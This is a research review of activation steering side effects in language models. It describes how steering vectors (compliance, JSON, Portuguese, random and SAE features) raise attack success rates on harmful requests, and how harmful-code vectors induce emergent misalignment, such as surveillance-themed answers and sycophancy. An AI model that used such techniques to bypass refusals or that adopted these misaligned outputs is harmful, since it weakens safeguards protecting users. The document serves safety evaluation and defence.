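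The full matrix took about 128,000 answers per model (67 behaviors × 96 prompts × 20 answers = 128,640), because the researchers steered nearly every behavior on the list, including those that turned out not to respond. Testing a single vector requires only one row, or 1,920 answers. Based on the computing times the researchers report, that would take roughly three hours on one data-center GPU, including the judge's scoring.

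### How common side effects were

Steering reliably changed the intended behavior for 47 to 52 of the 67 behaviors, depending on the model. The results for those vectors were:

| | Gemma-3 (4B) | Gemma-3 (12B) | Qwen2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors that changed their own behavior | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Significant side effects | 1,124 of 3,432 (33%) | 1,676 of 3,432 (49%) | 1,562 of 3,102 (50%) |
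| Median size of a significant side effect | 0.20 points | 0.25 points | 0.25 points |
| Significant side effects larger than half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

A typical vector therefore changed 22 to 33 other behaviors, but the number varied widely. In the smaller Gemma model, steering initiative (offering unrequested suggestions) affected 36 other behaviors, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected only nine.

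Each effect size is the change from the strongest negative steering to the strongest positive steering. Steering in one direction from an unsteered model would produce about half that change, or 0.10 to 0.13 points for a median effect. Most users would probably not notice that in a single answer. The largest effects would be easier to notice. For example, steering the smaller Gemma model toward clear explanations of policy raised initiative by 1.09 points across the full range.

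Some side effects are also nearly the same as the intended effect. For example, steering toward minimal answers lowered initiative by 0.90 points, but the judge's definition of a minimal answer already excludes volunteering extra information. Ong and colleagues checked for this problem by finding pairs of behaviors that almost never appeared together in unsteered text. Such pairs were no more common among the significant effects than among all pairs, so they don't account for the overall pattern. Still, the rate of 33% to 50% applies to this list of behaviors, and less closely related behaviors might give a lower rate.

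Random directions shifted the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal steering strength. This suggests that the side effects depend on the vectors' directions and not just their length. But the check covered only six cases with one random seed, and the median of 0.20 to 0.25 leaves out effects too small to be significant. Random vectors had noticeable effects in other experiments, so anyone running a scan should test their own random vectors too.

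The matrix was fairly reproducible. When the researchers rebuilt it from two separate halves of the prompts, the rank correlation between the halves was 0.73 to 0.86, and almost all of the 100 largest effects in each half had the same sign in the other. Differences between contexts were much less reliable. In the smaller Gemma model, they had a correlation of only 0.28 after the researchers subtracted each pair's average effect. The matrix can therefore show that a vector tends to lower empathy, but it provides only weak evidence that the vector does so more in coding than in customer support.

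### From terse to elaborate

Many of these side effects follow a single pattern. At one end are short answers that stick to the question, and at the other are long answers with examples, background and suggestions. This axis explained about 64% of the variance in each model's matrix. In other words, a large part of the matrix can be approximated by giving each vector one number and each measured behavior another:

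effect of vector i on behavior j ≈ aᵢ × bⱼ

Here aᵢ is how far vector i pushes answers toward elaboration, and bⱼ is how much behavior j changes when answers become more elaborate. Vectors for quite different behaviors can therefore have similar side effects. In the smaller Gemma model, for example, steering toward clear policy explanations and steering toward adding security checks to code each raised initiative by at least 0.9 points.

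Ong and colleagues also estimated how many separate patterns the matrix contains, using the participation ratio

PR = (Σ σₖ²)² / Σ σₖ⁴

where σₖ is the strength of pattern k. If five patterns were equally strong and the rest were absent, the ratio would be 5. After rescaling each behavior so that the most sensitive ones didn't dominate, the researchers got 4.6 to 4.9, compared with 23 to 26 when they shuffled the entries.

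The evidence mostly suggests that the axis is not just the result of the judge giving longer answers higher scores on everything. The axis remained after the correction for length described earlier, and in unsteered answers the main pattern explained only 9% to 10% of the variance in the same 67 scores. But the more a vector changed the length of answers, the further it lay along the axis, with a correlation of about 0.93, so a developer who sees answers get much longer or shorter should expect a set of related changes.

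A vector can have side effects even when length doesn't change. About half of the significant effects were mostly unrelated to the axis. In the Gemma models, safety behaviors were less related to it than other behaviors, so a vector could leave length unchanged and still change how the model responds to a risky request.

Brevity is also linked to other qualities when models are prompted rather than steered. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, studied style words that developers put in prompts. They took 12 common ones from 127 research papers and asked three models to "be concise", "be friendly" and so on. A judge then compared each answer with one that the same model gave without a style instruction, so a rate of 50% would mean no change. The judge rated concise answers more expert than the neutral ones only 25.6% of the time, and more helpful only 23.2%.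 Asking for efficiency had a milder effect, with rates of 37.8% and 33.8%.

This suggests that the models, the judge or both associate expertise with detail, so a vector for brevity may well have the same unwanted effect. The judge was an 8-billion-parameter model, and a busy expert might rate the short answers differently.

Cho and colleagues used steering only as an attempted repair. They told a Llama model to be concise and added a vector for expertise. The vector raised the rate for expertise from 28.1% to 66.0%, but it also had an off-target effect, lowering the rate for conciseness from 81.2% to 36.7%. The steered answers were judged less concise than those from a model with no instruction to be brief.

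### Side effects that differ by direction

Steering toward one behavior can increase a second, even when steering toward the second reduces the first. In the smaller Gemma model, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A plausible explanation is that a thorough answer has room to mention doubts, whereas an answer focused on doubts may include less of anything else. Ong and colleagues did not test this explanation.

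The two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of the pairs in which both were significant (39, 95 and 53 pairs in the three models). The researchers then applied a stricter test that requires both effects in a pair to hold up. All 39 pairs passed in the smaller Gemma model, as did 89 of the 90 with enough data in the larger one and 46 of the 53 in Qwen.

Cho and colleagues also found reversals with prompts. In a later version of their study, with eight models and answers of similar length, asking for expertise made task-related answers seem more curious, while asking for curiosity made them seem less expert. Measuring how a thoroughness vector affects uncertainty is therefore little help in predicting how an uncertainty vector affects thoroughness, which has to be tested separately.

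### Effects among safety-related behaviors

A list made up mostly of helpful habits could miss more important changes. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) assembled 18 datasets for *SteeringSafety*, covering nine areas that include refusal, bias, hallucination, social behavior, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgment. They steered a Gemma, a Llama and a Qwen model, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias. They tried five methods, including CAA and two that remove a direction from the activations instead of adding one.

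They call unintended change in the other areas entanglement, and measure it as

entanglement = √[ (1/n) Σ (steered score − unsteered score)² ]

where the sum covers the n datasets outside the steered area. Squaring prevents gains and losses from canceling, but it also means that improvements count as entanglement. The single number can hide a great deal. If one of 16 datasets fell by 40 points and the other 15 didn't move, the entanglement would be 10 points, the same as if all 16 had moved by 10. The results for each dataset are therefore more useful than the total.

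Social behavior and moral and political judgment changed most, whichever area the researchers steered. Average entanglement in these areas was more than 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other two models. The largest individual decline in social behavior was 76%. When the researchers suppressed refusal, the models became more sycophantic and did more to prolong conversations. Their scores on everyday moral questions also fell, by as much as 26%, with severe losses in Llama but almost none in Qwen.

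Reasoning changed by less than 2% in SteeringSafety, which seems to conflict with the 10-point loss on school mathematics that Raj measured. The difference is probably due to the choice of tests, because SteeringSafety tested reasoning mainly with multiple-choice questions, and Raj's settings also did well on those.

Steering against hallucination shifted the models' agreement with political statements by up to 28% to the left and up to 25% to the right, relative to their unsteered answers. Steering to stop answers from contradicting a supplied text moved Gemma left and Llama right. Someone choosing which behaviors to check would be unlikely to include political opinion, and anyone predicting one model's shift from the other's would have gotten the direction wrong. Part of such a shift could come from a preference for one answer position, like the letter preference that Gao and colleagues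 found, so it makes sense to ask each question with the answer options in both orders.

Two vectors made for the same purpose can have opposite side effects. Siu and colleagues used two methods to stop Llama from making unsupported claims. One also made the model contradict supplied texts less often, while the other, CAA, made it do so more often. A scan of one vector therefore can't establish the side effects of a vector produced by a different method.

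Siu and colleagues rejected any setting with a KL divergence above 0.1 on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, steering against refusal or hallucination was more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. The filter is easy to apply and worth using. But it compares only the model's predictions for the first token of each answer, so it can't detect changes that appear later, and considerable side effects remained even with the filter. Steering only on prompts that resembled the intended ones also reduced entanglement but didn't eliminate it.

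### Social bias and misleading totals

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), an early study of off-target effects, looked at 29 sparse autoencoder features related to social bias or political views in Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers measured bias with BBQ, a set of questions that a model can answer by relying on stereotypes, and with multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration. They first found that steering strengths from −5 to 5 barely changed the model's MMLU score.

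Off-target effects on the model's opinions appeared within that range, even though its capability score was stable. One feature was active in discussions of gender bias. Raising it from −5 to 5 increased gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%, although the feature wasn't necessarily active in text about age. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature about immigration itself changed it by 3.9.

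The feature's name was also a poor guide to its main effect. A label such as "gender bias awareness" describes the text in which a feature is active, not the effect of strengthening it, and strengthening this one made the model more biased. Two other features, for neutrality and for considering multiple perspectives, reduced bias in all nine categories of BBQ, so a broad side effect can also be beneficial. The study sampled only 10 answers per question, so some of the smaller changes may be noise.

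Steering can reduce one form of bias while worsening another, and a single bias score could hide this. In one of Siu and colleagues' experiments, steering a Qwen model to rely less on stereotypes in BBQ made it worse at rejecting toxic statements about demographic groups.

Raedler, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, tested steering meant to reduce stereotyped outputs in pretrained and fine-tuned models. It suppressed those outputs in the pretrained models, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. This difference did not show in the overall scores.

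For example, suppose a test gives a model three ways to continue a sentence, one stereotyped, one non-stereotyped and one irrelevant, and the model chooses them 45%, 35% and 20% of the time. Stereotyped choices then make up 45/80, or 56%, of the relevant ones. Now suppose steering cuts irrelevant choices to 5% and raises non-stereotyped ones to 50%. The stereotyped share falls to 45/95, or 47%, which looks like a reduction in bias, but the model still chooses the stereotype 45% of the time. Reporting all three percentages would show this.

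Raedler and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning makes activations point in more similar directions, which would make it harder to steer one behavior without affecting others. A vector tested on a pretrained model therefore needs testing again on the fine-tuned model that people will use.

### When steering toward a narrow fault spreads

Training a model to write insecure code can also make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Steering can do something similar. Dunefsky (2025), in *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, tested four vectors that led a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to write harmful code, then asked the steered model open questions unrelated to programming and counted telling words in 100 answers to each question.

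When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the steered model used words beginning with "surveil" in 2 to 27 answers, depending on the vector, and "suppress" in 3 to 19. Neither appeared in any unsteered answer. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, the model named Hitler in up to 17 answers with steering and in none without.

Counting words is a rough method, since it would also count an answer in which a ruler promises to end surveillance, but a judge's ratings likewise showed many more harmful answers. The harmful-code vectors often made the model refuse, so Dunefsky combined each with a second vector that reduced refusals, and tested that second vector alone as a control. Alone, it produced none of the answers about surveillance, suppression or Hitler, but it did produce 26 answers that used the word "nurturing" in response to a question about gender roles,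 about as many as two of the combinations did. Without the control, readers could easily have attributed the combinations' "nurturing" answers to the harmful-code vectors too.

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested six models with vectors derived from training on insecure code. They measured how often the models gave a harmful and coherent answer on two benchmarks:

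| Model | StrongREJECT, unsteered | StrongREJECT, steered | HEx-PHI, unsteered | HEx-PHI, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (4B) | 0.0% | 18.2% | 0.3% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 0.3% | 19.8% | 0.0% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3.5 (27B) | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5 (32B) | 1.6% | 57.5% | 4.3% | 62.0% |
| Gemma-3 (12B) | 2.9% | 11.2% | 2.7% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 2.2% | 20.5% | 4.3% | 34.0% |

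Vectors derived from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports also raised the rates in the largest Qwen3.5 model. Vectors from training on secure code had no comparable effect, which suggests that the flaws in the examples caused the increase, rather than training on code in general.

Both benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so a model can score badly on them just because it has stopped refusing. Dunefsky's questions measure something slightly different. A model with emergent misalignment may refuse direct harmful requests but give disturbing answers to innocent questions. The table is good evidence that a vector from a narrow source can weaken safety across many subjects, but weaker evidence that the models acquired harmful views. Dunefsky's results come closer to showing that, although they come from one model and a handful of questions.

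The rate of harmful answers can also rise and then fall as steering gets stronger. In the largest Qwen3.5 model, it was 0.3% at strength 1, 37.4% at 2.5, 12.8% at 3 and zero at 5. The zero isn't evidence that the model was safe again, because only 4 of 313 answers at that strength were coherent enough to count. A tester who tried only the weakest and strongest settings would have missed the high rate in between.

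## Checking whether the model still refuses harmful requests

A vector with a harmless purpose can make a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and ordinary benchmarks are unlikely to show this. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) added random vectors to Llama 3.1 8B at a strength that lowered its MMLU accuracy by less than 1%. The share of harmful answers to 100 harmful test requests rose from zero without steering to 4.6% with it.

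MMLU can't show whether a model still refuses harmful requests, because it contains almost nothing that a model should refuse. A model that had stopped refusing altogether could get the same score as before.

### Two rates and a direction

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Researchers use this term even when the requests are direct and don't try to trick the model. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. A test needs to measure both rates, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but a false refusal rate of 100%.

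The harmless requests should include some that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. One unsteered Llama 3 model refused only 2% of everyday instructions, so a test with only those would leave little room to see a drop in refusals. A slightly newer Llama model of the same size refused 57% of a deliberately difficult set of harmless requests.

Researchers have also found a direction in activation space that strongly affects refusal. This refusal direction is

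r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

measured at the last token of each request. Adding it makes a model more likely to refuse, even when the request is harmless, and removing it has the opposite effect. A steering vector built for some other purpose may point partly along this direction or against it, and so change refusal without anyone intending it. How well this overlap predicts the damage is a separate question.

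### Vectors for ordinary traits

Li and colleagues tested whether steered models still refuse harmful requests, using CAA vectors for nine traits chosen to have no explicit connection to refusal, including sycophancy, openness and coordination with other AI systems. They gave each of six models 100 harmful requests, first in plain form and then with two simple adversarial templates, which are fixed wordings designed to discourage refusal.

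On plain requests, steering typically changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. The templates made the changes much larger, up to a rise of 57 points for one combination of model and trait and a fall of 50 for another. The averages are more modest. These are the mean sizes of the change, up or down, over all traits and strengths:

| Model | Plain requests | First template | Second template |
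|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 3.7 points | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Llama 7B | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 4.2 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| Qwen 7B | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| Qwen 32B | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive. That mostly holds within the Qwen family when the requests use a template, although the 32B model changed less than the 14B model with the first template. It doesn't hold for plain requests.

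An introductory illustration in the paper gives Qwen 14B an attack success rate of 4% without steering and 42% with steering toward self-awareness alone. This 38-point rise on plain requests is hard to reconcile with the typical limit of 15 points and this model's average of 3.3, so the illustration is at best an extreme case.

Steering toward sycophancy or openness generally raised the attack success rate, as one might expect if it makes the model more compliant. Steering toward coordination with other AI systems lowered the rate, and reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect. A developer who steers a model away from coordinating with other AIs to make it safer could therefore make it more likely to answer harmful requests.

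False refusals moved the opposite way. In the Qwen models, steering toward self-awareness reduced them as the strength increased, while steering toward opposition to LGBTQ rights sharply increased them. A vector that lowers the attack success rate may therefore just be making the model refuse more requests overall, including harmless ones.

### A vector for JSON

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, tested two steering vectors that a developer might well want. The first makes a model more compliant. They built it from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a short refusal and a short agreement. The second makes the model answer in JSON, a format that other programs can read. They built it from the difference between activations on prompts with and without an instruction to use JSON.

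Both vectors had the intended effect. In three models, compliance steering reduced refusals of 100 harmless requests from 9 to 6, from 2 to 0 and from 18 to 1. JSON steering raised the share of outputs that were valid JSON by 6 to 13 percentage points.

The researchers then gave the steered models 400 harmful requests with no adversarial wording. Compliance steering raised Llama 3 8B's attack success rate from 2% to 38.5%. That model had refused only two of the harmless requests before steering, so the developer would have gained very little. JSON steering raised Llama 2 7B's rate from 0% to 11.5%.

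The compliance result isn't very surprising, because the compliance vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed, and the examples used to build it don't distinguish needless refusals from justified ones. The JSON result is more worrying, because an output format has no obvious connection to safety. A useful comparison would be to prompt the unsteered model for JSON. If the attack success rate rose just as much, the format would be responsible, and steering the model toward JSON would be no worse than prompting for it.

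Xiong and colleagues think that the damage happens in the first few tokens of the answer. The probability of a whole answer is

P(answer) = P(first k tokens) × P(remaining tokens | first k tokens)

A model usually continues a response the way it began, refusing after an apology and helping after it has started to help. If safety training mainly affects the opening, anything that replaces the apology can undo much of the training's effect. JSON steering might do this by making the model open with a bracket.

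Researchers measured the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered models at each token of harmful answers that another model had written to 125 harmful requests. The divergence was highest in the first few tokens and then fell quickly.

This pattern fits the explanation, but it also fits others. Both models were given the same prewritten answer, and after a few tokens that text would have been enough to make their predictions converge anyway. A better test would be to leave the first ten or so tokens unsteered and see whether the refusals came back.

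The researchers also found that steering moved the activations of harmful requests toward those of harmless ones. On a two-dimensional map of one late layer, 60.8% of harmful requests fell on the harmless side of a dividing line under compliance steering, and 58.2% under JSON steering. These percentages are rough because such maps distort distances. They are also nearly equal, even though compliance steering weakened refusal more.

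### Random directions and the Portuguese feature

Korznikov and colleagues' experiments suggest that a vector can weaken refusal without having any particular meaning. The researchers drew 1,000 random vectors and tested each on the same 100 harmful requests, in Llama, Qwen and Falcon models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. None of the models gave a harmful answer without steering.

*The Rogue Scalpel* first reported, in September 2025, that random vectors raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to between 2% and 27%. Its abstract for the ICLR 2026 conference and the revised paper of February 2026 both give a range of 1% to 13%.

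Gentler steering is probably the main reason. The revised paper's main experiment uses a relative strength of 0.75 for Llama and 0.5 for the other two models, at the middle layer. Korznikov and colleagues chose these values because MMLU accuracy held up there. When they tried a range of strengths on a single request, Llama's rate reached 18% at a relative strength of 2. One caption in the revised paper gives 668 as the number of sparse autoencoder features, out of 1,000, that each led to harmful answers on at least five requests, while the text gives 353. The higher number may be left over from the stronger setting.

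The upper end of the new range seems to come from requests about fraud and deception. Llama gave harmful answers to 13% of these, but to only 0.1% of requests about sexual content or economic harm. The overall averages, 4.6% for Llama and 3.8% for Qwen, are a better summary.

The results for random vectors mean that a refusal test needs random vectors as a control, just as a capability test does. They don't show that weak steering in an arbitrary direction is dangerous, because even the reduced strengths are large. Ong and colleagues measured how strongly the same Qwen model could be steered before its text deteriorated, and found limits as low as 0.3 for some vectors.

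Sparse autoencoder features did about as much damage as random vectors. In Llama, 1,000 features also averaged 4.6%, although at a somewhat later layer. When the researchers tested both on a single request under identical conditions, the features scored 1 to 4 points higher. Of the 1,000 features, 817 led to a harmful answer on at least one request. The worst feature, whose label described ordinary grammar, did so on 35 requests.

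In the best-known example, steering with a feature for Portuguese made Llama reply in Portuguese, as intended, but the model also complied with a harmful request that it had refused in English. A developer who wanted a Portuguese assistant would have seen the feature working and might not have checked whether the model still refused harmful requests. Here too, it would be useful to ask the unsteered model to answer the same request in Portuguese, since its safety training may be weaker in that language.

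Results on one request are a poor predictor of results on another. A feature that led to a harmful answer in one category, such as fraud, was usually not much more likely than average to do so in another category. This makes a quick check unreliable. Suppose a vector causes harmful answers to 5 of 100 requests, and a developer tests 10 of the 100 chosen at random. The developer has a 58% chance of picking none of the five and concluding that the vector is safe.

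### Plain requests and disguised ones

A model can keep refusing plain harmful requests and still become easier to trick. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, by Goyal and Daumé, therefore tests robustness as well as general ability and the refusal of plain harmful requests. Robustness here means that the model still refuses when someone disguises the request.

They applied the test to steering that is meant to reduce false refusals. This is a harder case than steering a trait such as openness, because the steered behavior lies so close to the one that needs protection. They used five methods on four models, and included refusals of harmful requests among the examples of good behavior so that the vectors would preserve them. The table gives the share of harmful requests that did not get a harmful answer, with the range of changes over the five methods:

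| Model | Plain, unsteered | Change with steering | Disguised, unsteered | Change with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 97% | −10 to +1 points | 55% | −30 to −19 points |
| Qwen 7B | 88% | −3 to +5 | 60% | −18 to −5 |
| Llama 3B | 95% | −8 to +1 | 92% | −15 to −8 |
| Gemma 2B | 92% | +4 | 60% | −16 to −10 |

All 20 combinations lost robustness, while most of the changes on plain requests were small. The paper's text gives the loss in Llama 8B as 35% to 55%, which is relative to the starting value and equals 19 to 30 percentage points.

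The models mostly kept their general ability, but the test for it was fairly weak. With 500 questions per benchmark, MMLU losses of 7 and 8 points in Llama 8B were not statistically significant, so the test could miss a loss that a developer would care about.

Steering may reduce refusals more on disguised requests than on plain ones simply because the model refuses disguised requests less reliably to begin with. For example, if steering lowers the log-odds of refusal by 1 on every harmful request, a 99% refusal rate on plain requests falls to 97.3%, which a test with 100 requests could easily miss. The same change lowers a 60% refusal rate on disguised requests to 35.6%.

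Goyal and Daumé found some support for this in the activations of the Qwen model, where disguised harmful requests lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. This idea would also explain why Li and colleagues' templates made the effects of steering so much larger. Xiong and colleagues found the same pattern when they used an automated method to reword harmful requests. Its success rate against Llama 2 was 77% without steering, 89% with JSON steering and 95% with compliance steering.

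Developers can test this by running the steered and unsteered models on the same adversarial prompts from a published benchmark, without writing their own. Many models do badly on such prompts even without steering, so developers need the unsteered score to tell whether steering made the model worse.

### When the answer is gibberish

A strongly steered model may respond to a harmful request with neither a refusal nor a harmful answer, because it can no longer write coherent text. The attack success rate then depends heavily on how the scoring treats incoherent responses. Suppose a model gets 100 harmful requests at each of two steering strengths. At the moderate strength, it gives 60 refusals, 10 harmful answers and 30 incoherent responses. At the high strength, it gives 5 refusals, 5 harmful answers and 90 incoherent responses. Between the two strengths, the attack success rate rises from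 40% to 95% if every response other than a refusal counts as a success, but falls from 10% to 5% if only harmful answers count.

| Scoring rule | Moderate steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|
| Any answer without a refusal phrase counts as a success for the attack | 40% | 95% |
| Incoherent answers count as safe | 10% | 5% |
| Incoherent answers don't count at all | 14% | 50% |

Stronger steering made the model safer according to the second rule but much more dangerous according to the other two. A reader couldn't tell from any of these percentages that the model had mostly stopped working.

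Searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" is quick, but it counts nonsense as compliance. It could also count compliance as refusal. Korznikov and colleagues saw a steered Llama model say it wouldn't write a scam email and then write one. The judge therefore has to read the whole answer.

Korznikov and colleagues used the second rule, with an LLM judge that always counted incoherent or repetitive answers as safe. This is reasonable for counting usable harmful answers, and it keeps broken text from inflating their estimates. But it makes very strong steering look harmless. In Falcon, the rate of harmful answers peaked at 3% at a relative strength of 0.75 and fell at higher strengths as the text broke down.

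Damaged text may also explain some of the apparent safety in one of Goyal and Daumé's experiments. The method with the smallest loss of robustness in the table, 5 points, also improved the Qwen model's safety on plain requests by 5 points. But it lowered the model's MMLU score by 29 points and raised the perplexity of its answers from about 4 to about 16.

Li and colleagues had their judge sort answers into three categories, safe, harmful and incomprehensible, and left the last out of the calculation:

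attack success rate = harmful answers / (all answers − incomprehensible answers)

In 99.8% of their result files, fewer than 5% of the answers were incomprehensible, so the choice made little difference. The choice matters far more when most of the text is incomprehensible. In the strong-steering example above, the 50% rate is based on only ten answers. It's best to report all three counts so readers can calculate whichever rate they want.

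The false refusal rate also needs a coherence check. Nonsense in response to a harmless request isn't a refusal, so a steering vector that makes the output incoherent can appear to fix excessive refusal.

The attack success rate also depends on how the judge defines harm. Li and colleagues told their judge to count an answer as harmful if it contained misleading information, even if it was otherwise harmless. This may be sensible for requests to write propaganda, but one of their nine vectors was for hallucination. That vector could have raised the attack success rate by making the model say false things, without making it less likely to refuse.

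A manual check of the judge should look for both false alarms and missed harmful answers. Korznikov and colleagues read 100 answers that their judge had marked as harmful and agreed with 94 of them. That is a good result, but it only covers false alarms. To find out how many harmful answers the judge had missed, they would also have had to read answers it had marked as safe.

### How many requests to test

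A test of 100 harmful requests can miss a low rate of harmful answers, just as a small sample can miss collapsed text. If the model gave harmful answers 3% of the time, the test would still have about a 5% chance of finding none.

Small increases are equally hard to confirm. Suppose three answers become harmful under steering and none become safe. If steering had no overall tendency, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. It takes six changes, all in the same direction, to bring that probability below 0.05. Many of the average changes that Li and colleagues measured on plain requests are only two to four requests out of 100, so any one of these changes could be due to the choice of requests.

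The requests should cover many kinds of harm, since Llama's rate of complying under random steering ranged from 0.1% to 13% across categories. A test with only requests about economic harm would have shown almost no compliance. With 100 requests, adding 20 random vectors as a control takes another 2,000 answers, about as many as a scan of 67 behaviors needs for one vector.

Xiong and colleagues recommend repeating the safety tests whenever the vector, layer or strength changes. Even a small adjustment can matter, because the rate of harmful answers can change sharply with strength, as it did in Cao and colleagues' experiments.

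## Predicting side effects before steering

Scanning one vector for side effects takes about 2,000 answers, so it would help to know beforehand which behaviors the vector is likely to change. The usual shortcut is to compare the steering vector with the directions of other behaviors, which requires no generated text, but researchers disagree about how well this works.

The comparison uses cosine similarity:

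cos(v, u) = (v · u) / (‖v‖ ‖u‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If overlap causes side effects, steering with a vector that has a negative cosine similarity to the refusal direction should make a model refuse less.

### Evidence that overlap predicts lost refusals

Li and colleagues have the best evidence for this. For each of their nine CAA vectors, they calculated how quickly the attack success rate (ASR) changed with steering strength:

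slope = [ASR at strength 1.5 − ASR at strength −1.5] / 3

For each model, they then fitted a straight line relating these slopes to the vectors' cosine similarities to the refusal direction. When an adversarial template told the model to begin with an agreeable sentence, cosine similarity explained 85% to 91% of the variation in the slopes in five of six models.

In the sixth model, Qwen 3B, it explained only 2%, probably because steering hardly changed that model's attack success rate with this template. On plain requests, it explained 66% in Qwen 3B and 61% to 92% across all six models. With a template that forbade apologies and disclaimers, it explained 64% to 98%.

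The effect was largest in the bigger models. In Qwen 32B with the first template, the fitted line implies that a vector with a cosine of −0.1 raises the attack success rate by about 19 points more per unit of strength than a perpendicular vector does. In Llama 7B, the difference is about 4 points.

Nine vectors are very few for such precise percentages. With nine points, a correlation of −0.93, which is typical of the five models, has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.99 to −0.70, so the cosine could explain anywhere from about half of the variation to nearly all of it. Li and colleagues also evaluated each line on the same vectors they used to fit it, and did not test it on new ones.

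The correlation doesn't show that the overlap causes the damage. Removing the overlap from the vectors shrank the changes in attack success rate by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model, so the cosine may partly be a marker for something else that the harmful vectors share.

### Damage without visible overlap

Korznikov and colleagues found that the sparse autoencoder features that weakened refusal in Llama had cosine similarities near zero with a known refusal direction. They conclude that simple overlap with that direction can't explain the damage. Their results with random vectors support the same conclusion, since a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given direction.

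This is a good argument against a large overlap but a weaker one against a small overlap, because the cosine ignores how far steering moves the activation. At a relative strength of 0.75, a vector with a cosine of −0.03 moves the activation against the refusal direction by about 2% of its typical length. A vector with a cosine of −0.2 does the same at a relative strength of 0.11. A better test would be whether features with slightly negative cosines did more damage than features with slightly positive ones.

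Another result suggests that the random vectors shared a component. Korznikov and colleagues averaged 20 random vectors that had each weakened refusal on the same request. The rescaled average led to about four times as many harmful answers on other requests as ordinary random vectors did. Averaging cancels much of what differs between vectors, so rescaling can make a small shared component up to √20, or about 4.5, times as large. At that limit, a cosine of −0.03 with the refusal direction would become about −0.13. Measuring the average vector's cosine with the refusal direction would help show whether the shared component lies along it.

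*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) tests the role of overlap more directly, by making the steering vector perpendicular to another behavior's direction at every layer:

v′ = v − [(v · u) / ‖u‖²] u

Steering with v′ still produced the other behavior, at rates as high as 60%, 70% and 80% in three test cases, so overlap can't be the whole explanation. One likely reason is that later layers transform the added vector, so it can be perpendicular to a direction at the layer where it is added but not a few layers later.

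### Results for other behaviors

Ong and colleagues used their scan of 67 behaviors to test the refusal check and then cosine similarity in general. If the refusal check worked, vectors with higher cosines should have made the models refuse more, but the correlations between cosine and refusal were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11 in the three models. Their 95% intervals all include zero, and the highest upper limit is 0.19, so the check is unlikely to be even moderately useful.

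Across all pairs of behaviors, cosine similarity explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variation in side effects for behaviors left out of the fit. Whitening rescales the activation space so that directions in which activations normally vary a lot count for less. It raised the first two figures to 22% and 23% but lowered the third. A developer would have to measure the side effects to know whether to use whitening, which would make the prediction unnecessary.

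Raj steered each of seven behaviors at a relative strength of 0.20 and measured the other six, at seven depths in four models, which gave 1,176 results. The cosine had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the signed effect, and the correlation was positive in all four models. Raj tested all 5,040 ways of assigning the seven behavior labels, and none gave as strong a result as the correct one, so the link is real, though weak. When Raj ignored the signs and compared only sizes, the correlation was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

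In *PERSONA* (2026), a study of personality steering, the similarity between two trait vectors also predicted the direction of a side effect better than its size. The vectors for nervousness and carelessness had a similarity of 0.60. Steering toward nervousness made the model more careless, but this effect was only 18% as large as the effect on nervousness.

The cosine between two steering vectors also depends on the layer. *ORBIT* (2026), which introduces a method for steering several attributes at once, reports that vectors for the same two attributes can be nearly perpendicular at one depth and strongly opposed at another. A cosine therefore only applies to the layer where it was calculated. Even there, its size is a poor guide to side effects, since the average side effect in Raj's experiment was 0.036 at 42% of the model's depth and at most 0.016 at the other six depths.

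### Why the studies disagree

The studies asked rather different questions:

| Study | Vectors | Outcome | Result for cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Nine CAA vectors per model | Harmful answers to harmful requests, with one template | Explained at least 85% of the variation in five of six models |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Sparse autoencoder features | Harmful answers to plain harmful requests | Near zero even for harmful features |
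| Ong and colleagues | 47 to 52 vectors per model | Judge's scores for written answers, mostly to harmless prompts | No positive link with refusal; explained at most 23% of all side effects |
| Raj | Seven CAA vectors per model | Probability of one answer out of two | Rank correlation of 0.29 with signed effects, 0.04 with their size |

The choice of vectors probably explains part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues tested two groups of vectors, one aligned with the refusal direction and one opposed to it. The cosine with the refusal direction is likely to predict differences between such groups, but it can't do much to separate a harmful feature from a harmless one if both have cosines near zero.

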